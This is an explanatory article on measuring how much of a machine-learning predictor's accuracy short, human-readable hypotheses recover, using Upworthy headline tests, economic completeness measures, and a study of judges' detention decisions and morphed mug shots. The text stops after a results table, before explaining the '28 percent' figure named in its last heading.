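# How Much of a Model's Predictive Signal Readable Hypotheses Can Recover

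## Predictors, readable hypotheses and the question between them

A machine learning model can learn to predict a judge's decision or a headline's popularity without anyone knowing which properties of the case or headline it relies on. Researchers in computer science and economics try to restate what such a model has learned as short sentences that a person can read and check. They then measure what fraction of the model's accuracy the sentences reproduce on their own. If the fraction is near zero, most of what makes the model accurate has not yet been put into words.

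Headlines are a convenient example. Upworthy, an American media site, wrote several headlines for each story, showed each visitor one of them at random, and counted clicks. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the records of 32,487 such experiments, run from January 2013 to April 2015, in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) reprint headlines from a few of these experiments in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, including one for a story about marijuana. A headline that began "If The Numbers 4 And 20 Mean Something To You" drew clicks from 0.94 percent of its visitors, and another that ended "So Why Do We Only Obsess About This One?" drew clicks from 0.60 percent.

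Suppose that a model reads two headlines like these and predicts which got more clicks, and that it is right more often than an experienced editor. Two sentences might describe part of what it has learned: "mentions being surprised or shocked" and "asks a question directly to the reader". Both come from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which turned the Upworthy archive into this guessing task. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites numbers about a text as a few active units, is one tool for finding such sentences. The 0.60 percent headline does ask a question, but one pair is very little evidence, so the rest of the method tests such sentences on thousands of pairs.

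### Outcome, predictor, hypothesis, annotator

The *outcome* is the real quantity that someone wants to predict. Movva and colleagues take the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates in each experiment, put the two in random order as A and B, and record a 1 if headline A had the higher rate and a 0 if headline B did. Random assignment keeps differences between audiences from being mistaken for differences between headlines, but it seems to have failed for part of the archive. Matias and colleagues believe that a web cache served only one version at a time between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, and they flag the experiments from those months so that others can exclude them.

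Even a sound experiment gives a noisy outcome. Upworthy tested each headline together with an image and showed each package to about 3,600 visitors on average. A package with a true click rate of 1 percent would therefore collect about 36 clicks, give or take six by chance. Some headlines win because of this random variation, which no model can predict.

The *predictor* is the trained model to be explained. It takes in a case, here a pair of headlines, and predicts the outcome. One version that Movva and colleagues use starts from an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model computes for each text so that similar texts get similar numbers. A regression then learns a weight for every number. People can see these weights but can't interpret them, because a direction in an embedding typically combines several concepts, as Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain in *Discovery and Hypothesis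 Generation with Unstructured Data*, a lecture for economists. A large language model can also act as the predictor. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) gives commercial models numbered pairs of Upworthy headlines and instructs them to name the winner of each pair without explanation.

This scheme applies beyond headlines. Dell and Rambachan write x for the case and y for the outcome, and the predictor estimates the average y for a given x. In their examples, x is a defendant's mug shot and y is the decision to detain, or x is an investigator's case note and y is the decision to open a child-protection case.

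A *readable hypothesis* is a short statement, in ordinary language, of a property that someone can check in each case. Dell and Rambachan treat it as a function h(x) that gives each case a number, often 1 or 0, to answer "does x exhibit this feature?" The statement doesn't include the property's effect on clicks, so whether questions, for example, attract or repel readers, and how strongly, has to be estimated from the data.

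The words "on each case" rule out descriptions of a whole group. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 a few texts from each of two groups and had it describe the difference. A typical completion would add that the sentences in the other group were ungrammatical. Their method had to check hypotheses on individual texts, so they blocked words like "group" from the output. They formally define a hypothesis as a comparison, which suits headline pairs. It holds of two texts if people consider the first to have more of the property than the second. They decide this by majority vote among paid crowd workers, and they acknowledge that there is no canonical way to interpret natural language.

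The *annotator* is whoever reads the hypothesis and marks whether, or how strongly, it applies to each case. The annotator sees the headline and the hypothesis but never the click counts. Most headlines are easy to mark, but some are harder, such as the third one from the marijuana experiment, "He Explains Why The Question 'What Are You Smoking' Is Actually Kind of Important". It contains a question but hardly asks the reader one, so two careful annotators could disagree.

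The marking is also a lot of work. Movva and colleagues test 20 hypotheses at a time on about 4,400 pairs of headlines, which takes some 176,000 marks, one for each hypothesis on each headline. They use GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to do the marking. Zhong and colleagues had earlier trained a network to stand in for crowd workers by approximating their answers.

### From sentences to predictions

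In a blog post on statistical models that contain natural language, Ruiqi Zhong explains the basic procedure using a different example, the question of which images are more likely to date from after 2020.

1. Propose hypotheses, such as "contains a medical concept" or "depicts a war scene".
2. Go through the images and mark each one 1 or 0 for each hypothesis.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the marks.

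Zhong points out that traditional statistics covers only the last of these steps and takes the other two for granted. Learning how much of a predictor's accuracy the hypotheses recover also requires comparing the regression's accuracy with the predictor's on the same fresh cases.

With headline pairs, a natural approach is to mark both headlines and subtract B's mark from A's. Suppose a logistic regression then gives "mentions being surprised or shocked" a weight of +0.5 and "asks a question directly to the reader" a weight of −0.4 (invented for illustration). A pair's score s is the weighted sum of the differences, and the regression converts it into a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

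| Surprise, A minus B | Question, A minus B | Score | Chance that A won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 0 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 0 | +1 | −0.4 | 40% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.9 | 71% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

In the last row, both headlines fit a sentence equally well or neither fits it, so the sentence contributes nothing and the regression can only guess at random. The predictor may still judge that pair confidently and correctly. Such pairs are likely to be common with only two sentences, and they could account for a good part of the predictor's advantage.

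The regression is deliberately simple because a more flexible model could find intricate patterns in the marks, and its accuracy would then depend partly on an unreadable way of combining the sentences.

This test works the same way whether the sentences come from an editor's hunch, a language model or the internal units of a network. For hypotheses that start from internal units, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that once a concept has a name, an annotator can mark the data for it directly, and the units are no longer needed. If the name is a bad one, the error will show up as marks that fail to predict.

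The final comparison gives the *recovered share*, which is how much the hypotheses improve on a guess made without them, divided by how much the predictor improves on that same guess.

### Held-out data, AUC and R²

*Held-out data* are cases that were not used to train the predictor or to find, choose or fit the hypotheses. A predictor that merely stores 8,000 training pairs with their winners, and guesses at random on any other pair, scores 100 percent on the training pairs and about 50 percent on fresh ones. Only the second score shows that it has learned nothing about headlines. If one in ten of the supposedly fresh pairs were a copy of a training pair, that score would rise to about 55 percent, and the predictor would seem to have learned a little. Upworthy sometimes reused a headline in several experiments, so separating the data by experiment would have left some identical headlines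 in both sets. Movva and colleagues instead made sure that no identical headline appears in both the training and the held-out pairs.

The same rule applies to readable hypotheses. Someone who tests hundreds of them on the same pairs and keeps the best will keep some that fit by chance. Dell and Rambachan describe the remedy as a firewall between generating hypotheses and the test set. They argue that if the firewall holds, it does not matter how the hypotheses were generated, although a language model trained on the test data may already have breached it.

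For outcomes with two values, researchers usually report the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. If a model gives two detained defendants scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and two released defendants 0.5 and 0.3, there are four pairs of one detained and one released defendant. The detained defendant has the higher score in three of them (0.4 against 0.5 is the exception), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

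Ties count as half in the AUC, so a yes-or-no hypothesis that fits few cases can have an AUC close to 0.5 even if it is always right about the cases it fits. For example, suppose a hypothesis fits one in ten detained defendants and no released defendants. When each detained defendant is compared with each released one, nine in ten comparisons are ties because neither defendant has the property. The AUC is 0.10 plus half of 0.90, or 0.55.

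For numerical outcomes the usual measure is *R²*, the fraction of the variation in the outcome that a set of variables accounts for. Suppose four restaurant reviews give 1, 3, 3 and 5 stars. Guessing the average, 3, for every review gives errors of 2, 0, 0 and 2, and their squares sum to 8. Suppose also that the hypothesis "complains about the staff" is true of the 1-star review and one of the 3-star reviews. The best guess is then 2 stars for reviews with the complaint and 4 for those without it. Each guess is off by one star, so the squared errors sum to 4 and R² is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. On held-out data R² can fall below zero, which means guessing the average would have done better.

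### Why the share matters

A predictor trained on Upworthy's headlines works well on similar headlines. It is hard to tell from the predictor itself how well it would do on another site or ten years later. Dell and Rambachan give this as the reason economists want more than accurate prediction. They write that theories carry over to settings with little data, where an opaque algorithm may fail, and that people can teach an interpretable finding and build on it.

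The sentence about questions can be tested outside Upworthy. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (2025), by Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, lists earlier experiments on question headlines, all conducted elsewhere. In one lab study, 2,057 participants rated their intention to read on a five-point scale. Another experiment had 900 participants select from a list, and a field study counted clicks. These experiments required a definition of a question headline, but not Upworthy's data or a trained model. If such a test contradicts the sentence, researchers learn where it stops being true.

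The share of a predictor's accuracy that readable hypotheses recover measures how much science has gained from them. Without this measure, a list of twenty plausible hypotheses looks like an explanation whether it recovers most of the accuracy or a tenth of it.

How much of the signal readable hypotheses recover matters more urgently to people who must decide whether to trust a model. If the model predicts better than they do, they cannot check it against their own guesses, because any disagreement may be their mistake. They can look at its past accuracy, but Peng and colleagues warn that accurate models may rely on illegitimate or spurious features, and cite repeated cases from healthcare. Readable hypotheses give these people something to approve or reject. But if the hypotheses recover 30 percent of the model's advantage, the other 70 percent could come from any properties, including ones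 they would have rejected if they had seen them.

### Recovering, describing and using

The share measures how well the marks predict clicks, so a high share does not prove that the predictor uses the properties the sentences describe. Suppose the headline predictor responds to the question mark as a character and to nothing else about questions. The sentence "asks a question directly to the reader" would still recover nearly all of the accuracy this gives the predictor, because most headlines that ask a question end in a question mark. But it would be wrong about the predictor. Deleting the question mark from a headline and running the predictor again would show the error, while annotating and regressing on the original headlines would not reliably do so.

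The accuracy the sentences recover doesn't show whether a person can use them. In the procedure above, an annotator applies each sentence thousands of times and a regression weighs the marks to several decimal places. A human reader gets the list, perhaps with the weights, and has to apply the sentences and combine the results in their head. They may understand "surprised or shocked" more narrowly than the annotator did, or lose track after a few sentences. They may also already know what the sentences describe. An editor who has avoided question headlines for years gains nothing from the sentence about questions, however much accuracy it recovers.

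## How the recovered share is calculated

Economists have calculated this kind of fraction for their own theories since at least 2017. They call it *completeness*, and Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define it as

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) ÷ (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

All three errors are averages over held-out cases. The baseline is a naive rule, such as guessing at random. The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible rule using the same information about each case. A theory scores 0 if it does no better than the baseline and 1 if it reaches the lowest achievable error.

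The recovered share uses the readable hypotheses in place of the theory and the predictor in place of the best possible rule. In an invented example, guessing gets 50 percent of headline pairs wrong, the hypotheses get 40 percent wrong and the predictor gets 30 percent wrong. The hypotheses remove 10 of the 20 percentage points of error that the predictor removes, so the recovered share is one half.

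### Why accuracy needs a ceiling

Accuracy alone is hard to interpret because some outcomes are noisier than others. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that 55 percent accuracy would be striking for predicting the direction of a stock price but very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth.

The 2021 version of their paper has an example in which a yes-or-no outcome depends on two yes-or-no features, and all four combinations are equally common. A theory gives both features the same weight, so it predicts a 50 percent chance of a yes whenever exactly one is present. If that is the true chance, the theory's mean squared error is 0.125, the lowest possible. If the true chance is instead 90 percent when only feature A is present and 10 percent when only feature B is, the theory's error is still 0.125, but a rule with separate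 weights for A and B would have an error of 0.045. Measured against a baseline of always guessing 50 percent, which has an error of 0.25, the theory is 100 percent complete in the first case and 61 percent complete in the second.

Economists can estimate the lowest achievable error with a *lookup table* if many people have responded to the same case. The table has one row per case and predicts the average or most common response to that case in the training data. With enough responses per row, no theory that uses only the case can predict better. Fudenberg and colleagues had between 50 and 179 responses per case on average, and the method needs that many. When they kept only a tenth of their data on imitation coin flips, the table's error rose from 0.2441 to 0.2592, which is worse than the 0.25 from guessing.

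A lookup table doesn't work for headlines because almost every pair occurs only once, and a new pair has no row in the table. Researchers therefore use the most accurate trained predictor they have, which can learn from similar cases as well as identical ones. Fudenberg and colleagues compared the two approaches by training bagged decision trees, which average the predictions of many chains of yes-or-no splits, on the same data as their tables. The trees were almost as accurate as the table for lotteries (an error of 65.65 against 65.58) and for coin flips (0.2442 against 0.2441). In one set of games, however, the trees mispredicted 45 percent of moves and the table 41 percent. With the trees as the ceiling instead of the table, a theory that is 68 percent complete for those games would appear to be 81 percent complete.

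Apart from sampling error, a trained predictor can't do better than the best possible predictor, so a share measured against the trained predictor is an upper bound on completeness. This matters a great deal to someone who reads the share as a fraction of everything predictable about clicks, but not much to someone who only wants to know how much of *this predictor's* advantage people can put into words.

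The ceiling also depends on what information the rule can use. In the lottery data, Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their responses to five of the lotteries. Knowing a person's group lowered the achievable error on other lotteries to about 55. A headline predictor given only the words has a similar limit, because it can't use the image that Upworthy showed with them. Hypotheses that recovered all of its accuracy would still leave out whatever the images contributed.

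### Lotteries, games and imitation coin flips

Fudenberg and colleagues calculated completeness for well-known theories in three areas of experimental economics.

| Problem and theory | Baseline error | Theory's error | Lowest achievable error | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lotteries, prospect theory | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games A, cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
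| Games B, cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Games C, cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Coin flips, Rabin (2002) | 0.25 | 0.2494 | 0.2441 | 10% |
| Coin flips, Rabin and Vayanos (2010) | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The lottery data come from an experiment in which 179 students in Zurich each considered 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes. For each lottery they stated their *certainty equivalent*, the lowest sure payment they would prefer to the lottery. The baseline prediction is the lottery's expected value. Cumulative prospect theory adds that people value money on a curved scale and distort probabilities. Its mean squared error is 68.43, which is 34 percent lower than the baseline's. This is nearly all of the reduction possible for a rule that gives one prediction per lottery, because the students valued the same lottery differently. The choice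 of baseline hardly matters here. When Fudenberg and colleagues replaced expected value with a range of simple risk-averse rules, completeness never fell below 89 percent.

Expected utility theory, which has the curved scale but not the distorted probabilities, does much worse, at 11 percent on the same data in the 2019 version.

Each game is a small grid of payoffs. Two players each choose one of three moves without seeing the other's choice, and the task is to predict one player's move in a game that player has never played before. The errors in the table are the fractions of moves that cognitive hierarchy theory predicts incorrectly. In this theory, the least sophisticated players move at random, the next level plays the best response to random moves, and higher levels respond to a mixture of the levels below them. For games A and B, according to the 2019 version, the theory always predicted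 the best response to random moves. A person could write that prediction as the readable hypothesis "this move pays best if the opponent chooses at random".

That sentence does well in games C, which Fudenberg and colleagues selected because one move is far better than the others against an opponent who plays at random. In games A, no move is always worse than another. In games B, the two players could together earn much more than they would by following the theory. The theory makes fewer mistakes in B than in A, but it is equally complete in both because people's moves in B are also easier to predict.

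For the coin-flip problem, the researchers paid people online to make up random-looking sequences of eight flips. After they removed participants who kept repeating the same sequence, 21,975 sequences from 471 people remained. The task is to use the first seven flips to estimate the probability that the eighth is heads. People who make up coin flips switch between heads and tails too often, and both theories in the table build on this tendency.

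*The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017), an early version of this work, covered only the coin flips. The theories recovered roughly 15 percent of the lookup table's improvement over guessing. The errors were 0.250 for guessing, 0.249 for the theories and 0.243 for the lookup table. In variants with other symbols or sequence lengths, the theories recovered no more than 20 percent.

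These percentages are less certain than the one for lotteries. The best theory improves on guessing by 0.0008, and the standard error of its error is 0.0007. The result also depends on which sequences are included. When the 2021 analysis was limited to each person's first 25 sequences, completeness fell from 14 to 5 percent because the lookup table's improvement on guessing nearly tripled, from 0.0059 to 0.0174, while the theory's hardly changed. The theories miss most of the predictable pattern, but the exact fraction is uncertain.

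What the theories miss may be easy to describe. Fudenberg and colleagues built a lookup table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips, and it achieved 59 percent of the possible improvement, about four times as much as the better theory. Kleinberg and colleagues had already given standard learning algorithms a set of features based on earlier research, which brought them close to the full lookup table. The algorithms kept much of their advantage over the theories even when limited to a few features. Kleinberg and colleagues took this to mean that researchers roughly knew what to look at but had not combined it well. Similarly, a list of readable hypotheses could contain the right sentences and still recover little if a weighted sum is the wrong way to combine them.

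Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reviews results of this kind across economics. Economic models are nearly complete for certainty equivalents of lotteries with two or three outcomes, for some choices between risky options, and for average rates of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They fall far short of machine learning when a lottery's probabilities are unknown and when the task is to predict how often people choose each of two lotteries. They also fall short in predicting the distribution of first moves in a game and the course of repeated play. Liang considers it an open question whether anything systematic separates these two groups of problems. She also warns that, with more training data, machine learning might outperform economic models that now look complete.

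In one of her examples, people played a game repeatedly, and a standard model of how players learn from experience was only about 30 percent complete. Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita looked at which inputs mattered most to the machine learning models and noticed that players mentally sorted their moves into two classes. They added to the standard model whether a player had recently chosen a move from the same class. With this addition, which takes one sentence to explain, the model predicted as well as the best algorithm, closing the gap of about 70 percent.

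### The share depends on the accuracy scale

Completeness works with any measure of error, and different measures can give very different shares for the same predictions. Suppose a set of readable hypotheses has an AUC of 0.70, the predictor has an AUC of 0.80, and guessing gives 0.50. On the AUC scale, the hypotheses recover 0.20 of a possible 0.30, or 67 percent.

To convert this to R² requires some assumptions about the scores. Let half of the cases be positive and half negative, and let the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Write *d* for the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one is then

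AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An AUC of 0.70 corresponds to d = 0.74, and an AUC of 0.80 to d = 1.19.

Each group's average lies d/2 from the overall average, which contributes d²/4 to the variance of the scores. The spread within the groups contributes 1. The fraction of the variance that goes with the outcome is therefore

R² = (d²/4) ÷ (1 + d²/4) = d²/(d² + 4)

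This is also the R² of a regression that predicts the outcome from the score, because a squared correlation is the same in both directions. It is 0.121 for the hypotheses and 0.262 for the predictor, so the hypotheses recover only 46 percent on this scale.

*Log loss* gives a similar result. For each case, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Always predicting 50 percent gives a log loss of 0.693 per case. If both sets of scores are converted into the correct probabilities, the log loss is 0.629 for the hypotheses and 0.542 for the predictor.

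| Scale | Guessing | Hypotheses | Predictor | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Cases classified correctly | 50% | 64.5% | 72.4% | 65% |
| R² | 0 | 0.121 | 0.262 | 46% |
| Log loss | 0.693 | 0.629 | 0.542 | 43% |

The four rows describe the same two sets of scores. When d is small, the AUC and the percentage of correct classifications rise roughly in proportion to d, while R² and the improvement in log loss rise roughly in proportion to d². The hypotheses achieve 62.3 percent of the predictor's d, so these proportions would give a share of about 62 percent on the first two measures and 39 percent (0.623²) on the other two. All four actual shares are somewhat higher because every scale flattens out as the groups move apart.

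The difference between scales affects how people should interpret the remainder. Suppose the predictor's score is the sum of two parts that are equally informative and, within each group, independent of each other. If the hypotheses describe one part perfectly and miss the other entirely, they capture half of the predictor's information, but the recovered share is 75 percent on the AUC scale, compared with 58 percent on the R² scale and 54 percent with log loss. The AUC gives more credit to the first discoveries than to later ones, so a remainder of 25 percent on that scale can represent as much information as the hypotheses contain.

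All of the scales are valid, but they suit different purposes. A news editor who only needs to rank headlines cares about AUC, while someone who bets on the probabilities cares about log loss. For judging how much of a model's predictive signal people have put into words, R² and log loss seem better because they give values closer to one half in this example. Log loss also underlies the compression-based version of completeness that Cueva (2026) proposes in *Theory as Data Compression*.

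The published percentages also call for caution, because they are based on different measures of error. Fudenberg and colleagues count wrong classifications for games but use squared error for lotteries and coin flips, although they write that their ratio makes it easier to compare settings with different measures. They show that with squared error, and the average outcome as the baseline, completeness is exactly the theory's R² divided by the best achievable R². The 14 percent for coin flips is therefore close to a ratio of R²s, and comparing it with a share calculated from two AUCs would not show how many times worse the theory of coin flips is.

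### Restrictiveness

A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Testing on held-out data exposes a theory that has fitted the noise in its training data, but a very flexible theory with plenty of data will predict new cases well however people behave. Its success is therefore weak evidence about why they behave that way.

In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure this flexibility by generating random patterns of behaviour that satisfy a few basic conditions. They fit the theory to each pattern as closely as possible and average the remaining errors. They then divide this average by the average error of a baseline rule on the same patterns and call the result *restrictiveness*. It is 0 for a theory that can fit every pattern exactly and 1 for a theory that does no better than the baseline.

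They use approximate fit because exact fit can mislead. Suppose a theory predicts two numbers between 0 and 1, so each possible data set is a point in a square. One theory allows every point where the second number is larger than the first, which is half the square. Another allows alternate cells of a fine checkerboard, also half the square. An older measure, proposed by the economist Reinhard Selten in 1991, counts the fraction of data sets that a theory fits exactly, so both theories get the same score. But every point in the square is close to a permitted cell of the checkerboard, so the second theory excludes almost nothing of substance. Its restrictiveness is about 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the first theory.

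For lotteries, the invented certainty equivalents had to lie between the two prizes and rise when a prize or the chance of the larger prize rose. On the 25 lotteries over gains from the Zurich experiment, a three-parameter version of prospect theory was 95 percent complete, but its restrictiveness was only 0.28, meaning it would have fitted most other sensible patterns of answers fairly well too. Disappointment aversion, a rival theory in which people especially dislike outcomes below a lottery's certainty equivalent, had a restrictiveness of 0.47 because it rules out more patterns. It was only 27 percent complete because those patterns include much of what the students did.

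So the high completeness of prospect theory is weaker evidence for its psychology than it first appears. However, Fudenberg and colleagues found that the parameter for the curvature of the probability distortion improves completeness a lot while reducing restrictiveness only a little. Another parameter, which raises or lowers the whole curve, adds a lot of flexibility but improves completeness only a little. Liang adds that prospect theory becomes more restrictive for lotteries with more than two outcomes, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence for the theory.

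In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) draws each theory's parameters from a distribution based on earlier research, then scores its predictions on the Zurich lotteries over gains without fitting it to those data. Prospect theory keeps 66 percent of the completeness it has when fitted, so about two thirds of its success could be achieved using earlier research alone, and the rest came from tuning. Expected utility keeps 85 percent, though its fitted completeness was probably low to begin with, given its 11 percent on the full data. Disappointment aversion keeps 3 percent.

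Language models and software agents have no list of parameters to inspect, but Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, test their flexibility with invented data. They give a prediction procedure some noise-free examples of an invented pattern and measure how well it predicts the rest. On the lottery data, a language model that answered directly and an agent that wrote and ran code were almost equally complete. The agent was much better at fitting invented patterns, so its accuracy on the lottery data is weaker evidence about how people value lotteries. A two-parameter version of prospect theory came close to both in completeness and was considerably more restrictive.

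Readable hypotheses can be too flexible in the same way, because a regression fits a weight to each one. A long enough list of sentences about topic, tone, length and grammar would describe headlines well enough to predict almost any outcome that depends on the text. A researcher could check for this by giving random weights to the numbers in the headlines' embeddings, labeling the headline with the higher total in each pair the winner, and fitting the same marks to these invented winners. If the hypotheses recover half of the predictor's advantage on real clicks and also half of what is predictable about the invented winners, they are a good general description of headlines and reveal little about clicks in particular. If they recover half of the advantage on real clicks but almost none of what is predictable about the invented winners, they describe properties that matter for clicks.

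## Hypotheses named by people: the study of judges and mug shots

Economists had theories of lotteries and games long before anyone measured how complete those theories were. There is usually no such theory for photographs, so someone first has to find out what a predictor has learned from them. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) paid online workers to do this for a neural network that predicts from a mug shot whether a judge will jail the defendant until trial.

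The decisions come from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant awaits trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant flees or gets arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan matched arrests from 2017 to early 2020 with mug shots from the sheriff's website. They trained the network on 22,696 cases and report results for 9,604 others, with no defendant in both sets. Judges detained 23.3 percent of those 9,604. They set aside a further 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted the article, and the main results on those cases were similar.

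### What a mug shot predicts

The network that used only the pixels of the mug shot had an AUC of 0.625. When Ludwig and Mullainathan combined it with a model that used the charge, prior record, age and gender, the AUC was 0.780. Guessing would give 0.5, so the mug shot alone achieves 44.6 percent of the combined model's improvement over guessing (0.125 of 0.280). The corresponding R²s are 0.03 and 0.11, a share of 27.3 percent. They therefore say that the face accounts for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Some of this signal is also available without the photograph, because a mug shot shows a defendant's gender and approximate age, which the second model already uses.

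The network predicts whether judges will jail defendants. Its predictions are not evidence that faces reveal who will commit a crime, an idea that Ludwig and Mullainathan dismiss as phrenology. The quarter of defendants with the highest predictions were 20.4 percentage points more likely to go to jail than the quarter with the lowest, compared with a difference of 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes.

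Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether the network had only rediscovered what researchers already knew. They collected the defendants' gender, age, race and skin tone, along with ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy they looked, traits that earlier psychology research had linked to people's reactions to faces. They also asked online workers to guess which of two defendants a judge had detained, and the workers were right 51.4 percent of the time. Together, these characteristics, ratings and guesses account for 22.3 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. Gender alone accounts for 19.5 percent.

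Dell and Rambachan describe the other 78 percent as predictive signal that known features leave unexplained. That figure is probably too high because, as Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge, some of the variation may be error unrelated to the judges. A better test is how well each set of variables predicts the judges' actual decisions. The network has an R² of 0.0331, the demographic variables and psychological ratings have 0.0162, and all of them combined have 0.0370. Adding the network to the known features therefore raises R² by 0.0208, so the known features don't capture about 63 percent of the network's own R².

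### Morphing a face

A saliency map, a common way to inspect an image network, highlights the pixels that most affect the prediction. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that predicts age, it highlighted almost the whole face. Even a more selective map would not show how the highlighted part has to change to alter the prediction. Comparing real photographs of defendants with high and low predictions is also difficult, because any two faces differ in many ways unrelated to detention.

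They therefore made pairs of artificial faces that are as similar as possible except in predicted detention. Changing a photograph's pixels directly, in whatever direction raises the prediction fastest, soon produces an image that no longer looks like a face. To prevent this, they trained a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image, and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these images from real mug shots. As the two networks train against each other, the generator's images become realistic.

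In the 2023 working paper, Ludwig and Mullainathan describe the morphing itself. It starts from a random list of 512 numbers, z, and changes the list in small steps:

z ← z − 0.1 × ∇m(G(z))

Here G(z) is the face that the generator makes from z, and m is the network's predicted probability of detention for that face. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which small changes to z raise the prediction fastest. The procedure repeatedly subtracts the gradient, which lowers the prediction, until the prediction is 10 percent or less. It then returns to the starting face and adds the gradient until the prediction is at least 35 percent, and the two end points form a pair.

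A morph can show only features that the generator can produce. By one standard measure, about 57 percent of the real training photographs closely resemble something in the generator's range. That share is higher than for well-known generators of ordinary portraits, but the network could still rely on features that never appear in a morph.

### The test on age

Before using the method on detention, Ludwig and Mullainathan tested it on age, a property that everyone can name. They morphed faces to raise or lower the age network's prediction and showed each participant 50 pairs. Participants knew only that the faces in a pair differed in some hidden property. They guessed which face had more of that property and learned after each guess whether they were right. After the first ten pairs, which were treated as practice, they chose the older face 97.8 percent of the time. When they described the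 difference in their own words, 81.5 percent of the descriptions mentioned age or hair color.

So the morphs can convey a concept to people who don't know what to look for. But age is an easy case, because it changes a face dramatically and people have a word for it. Differences in detention risk can be much subtler, according to the working paper.

### From pairs of faces to words

For detention, 54 participants each looked at 50 morphed pairs and guessed which defendant was more likely to go to jail, earning a small payment for each correct answer. They improved with practice, reaching 67 percent correct after 30 pairs. They then wrote down what they thought the difference was, and common words included "shaved", "cleaner", "scruffy" and "moustache".

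Ludwig and Mullainathan left it to the participants to interpret the faces, because researchers might see their own ideas in them, as people do in the ink blots of a Rorschach test. Three research assistants who did not know the findings sorted the participants' comments into categories, and a comment counted only if at least two of them agreed on its category. Nearly 40 percent of the participants mentioned how well-groomed the defendant looked.

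This is a readable hypothesis, but agreement among participants does not show that it is right. A separate group of 343 annotators therefore rated the real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. The R² between their average ratings and the network's predictions is 0.0247. The predicted risk of detention is 1.74 percentage points lower for a defendant whose grooming is rated one standard deviation better. The annotators often disagreed about the same photograph, which probably lowers the R².

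### Finding a second feature

Repeating the procedure unchanged would produce more pairs that differ in grooming. One remedy is to remove the part of each morphing step that changes grooming. But nobody has rated the artificial faces for grooming, and rating each one before taking the next step would be far too slow, since a morph takes hundreds of steps. A network can estimate grooming instead, but its estimates are off by an average of 0.63 points on the nine-point scale. These errors would not cancel out, because every step moves towards higher detention risk, which goes with worse grooming, and the estimates would tend to miss a gradual decline.

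Ludwig and Mullainathan changed the training data instead. They matched each detained defendant with a released one who had the same grooming rating and skin tone, then trained a new network on the matched pairs. Grooming does not help predict detention in these data, so the new network should not learn to use it. Its gradients produce faces that differ in detention risk for other reasons. As a final adjustment, the working paper adds a random search near one of the two end points for a face whose predicted grooming and skin tone match the other's. The control is still imperfect, and some of the published pairs seem to differ slightly in grooming and perhaps in age.

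Another 52 participants described the new pairs, using words such as "wider", "rounded" and "jaw". About 22 percent of their comments were about how heavy or full the face was. Annotators rated the real mug shots on this feature, and their ratings had an R² of 0.0384 with the original network's predictions. The network tended to predict a lower risk of detention for heavier faces.

The heavy-faced hypothesis accounts for more of the predictions than the well-groomed one, although participants found it later. Ludwig and Mullainathan explain that the order of discovery depends on how noticeable a feature is to people as well as on how much it matters to the prediction. The two features hardly overlap, since their combined R² of 0.0603 is close to the sum of their separate values.

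### Why 6 percent and 28 percent are both correct

The article measures the hypotheses against two targets, the network's predictions and the judges' decisions. The R² values below are adjusted, with a small deduction for each variable in the regression.

| Variables | R² with the network's predictions | R² with judges' decisions | AUC for judges' decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-groomed | 0.0247 | 0.0021 | 0.531 |
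| Heavy-faced | 0.0384 | 0.0042 | 0.544 |
| Both | 0.0603 | 0.0061 | 0.553 |
| Demographics and psychological ratings | 0.2195 | 0.0162 | 0.586 |
| All of these plus workers' guesses | 0.2727 | 0.0218 | 0.601 |
| The network's prediction | 1 | 0.0331 | 0.625 |

The 6 percent (0.0603 in the first column of results) is the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the two features account for. To reach 100 percent, the features would have to reproduce every prediction, including the network's mistakes.

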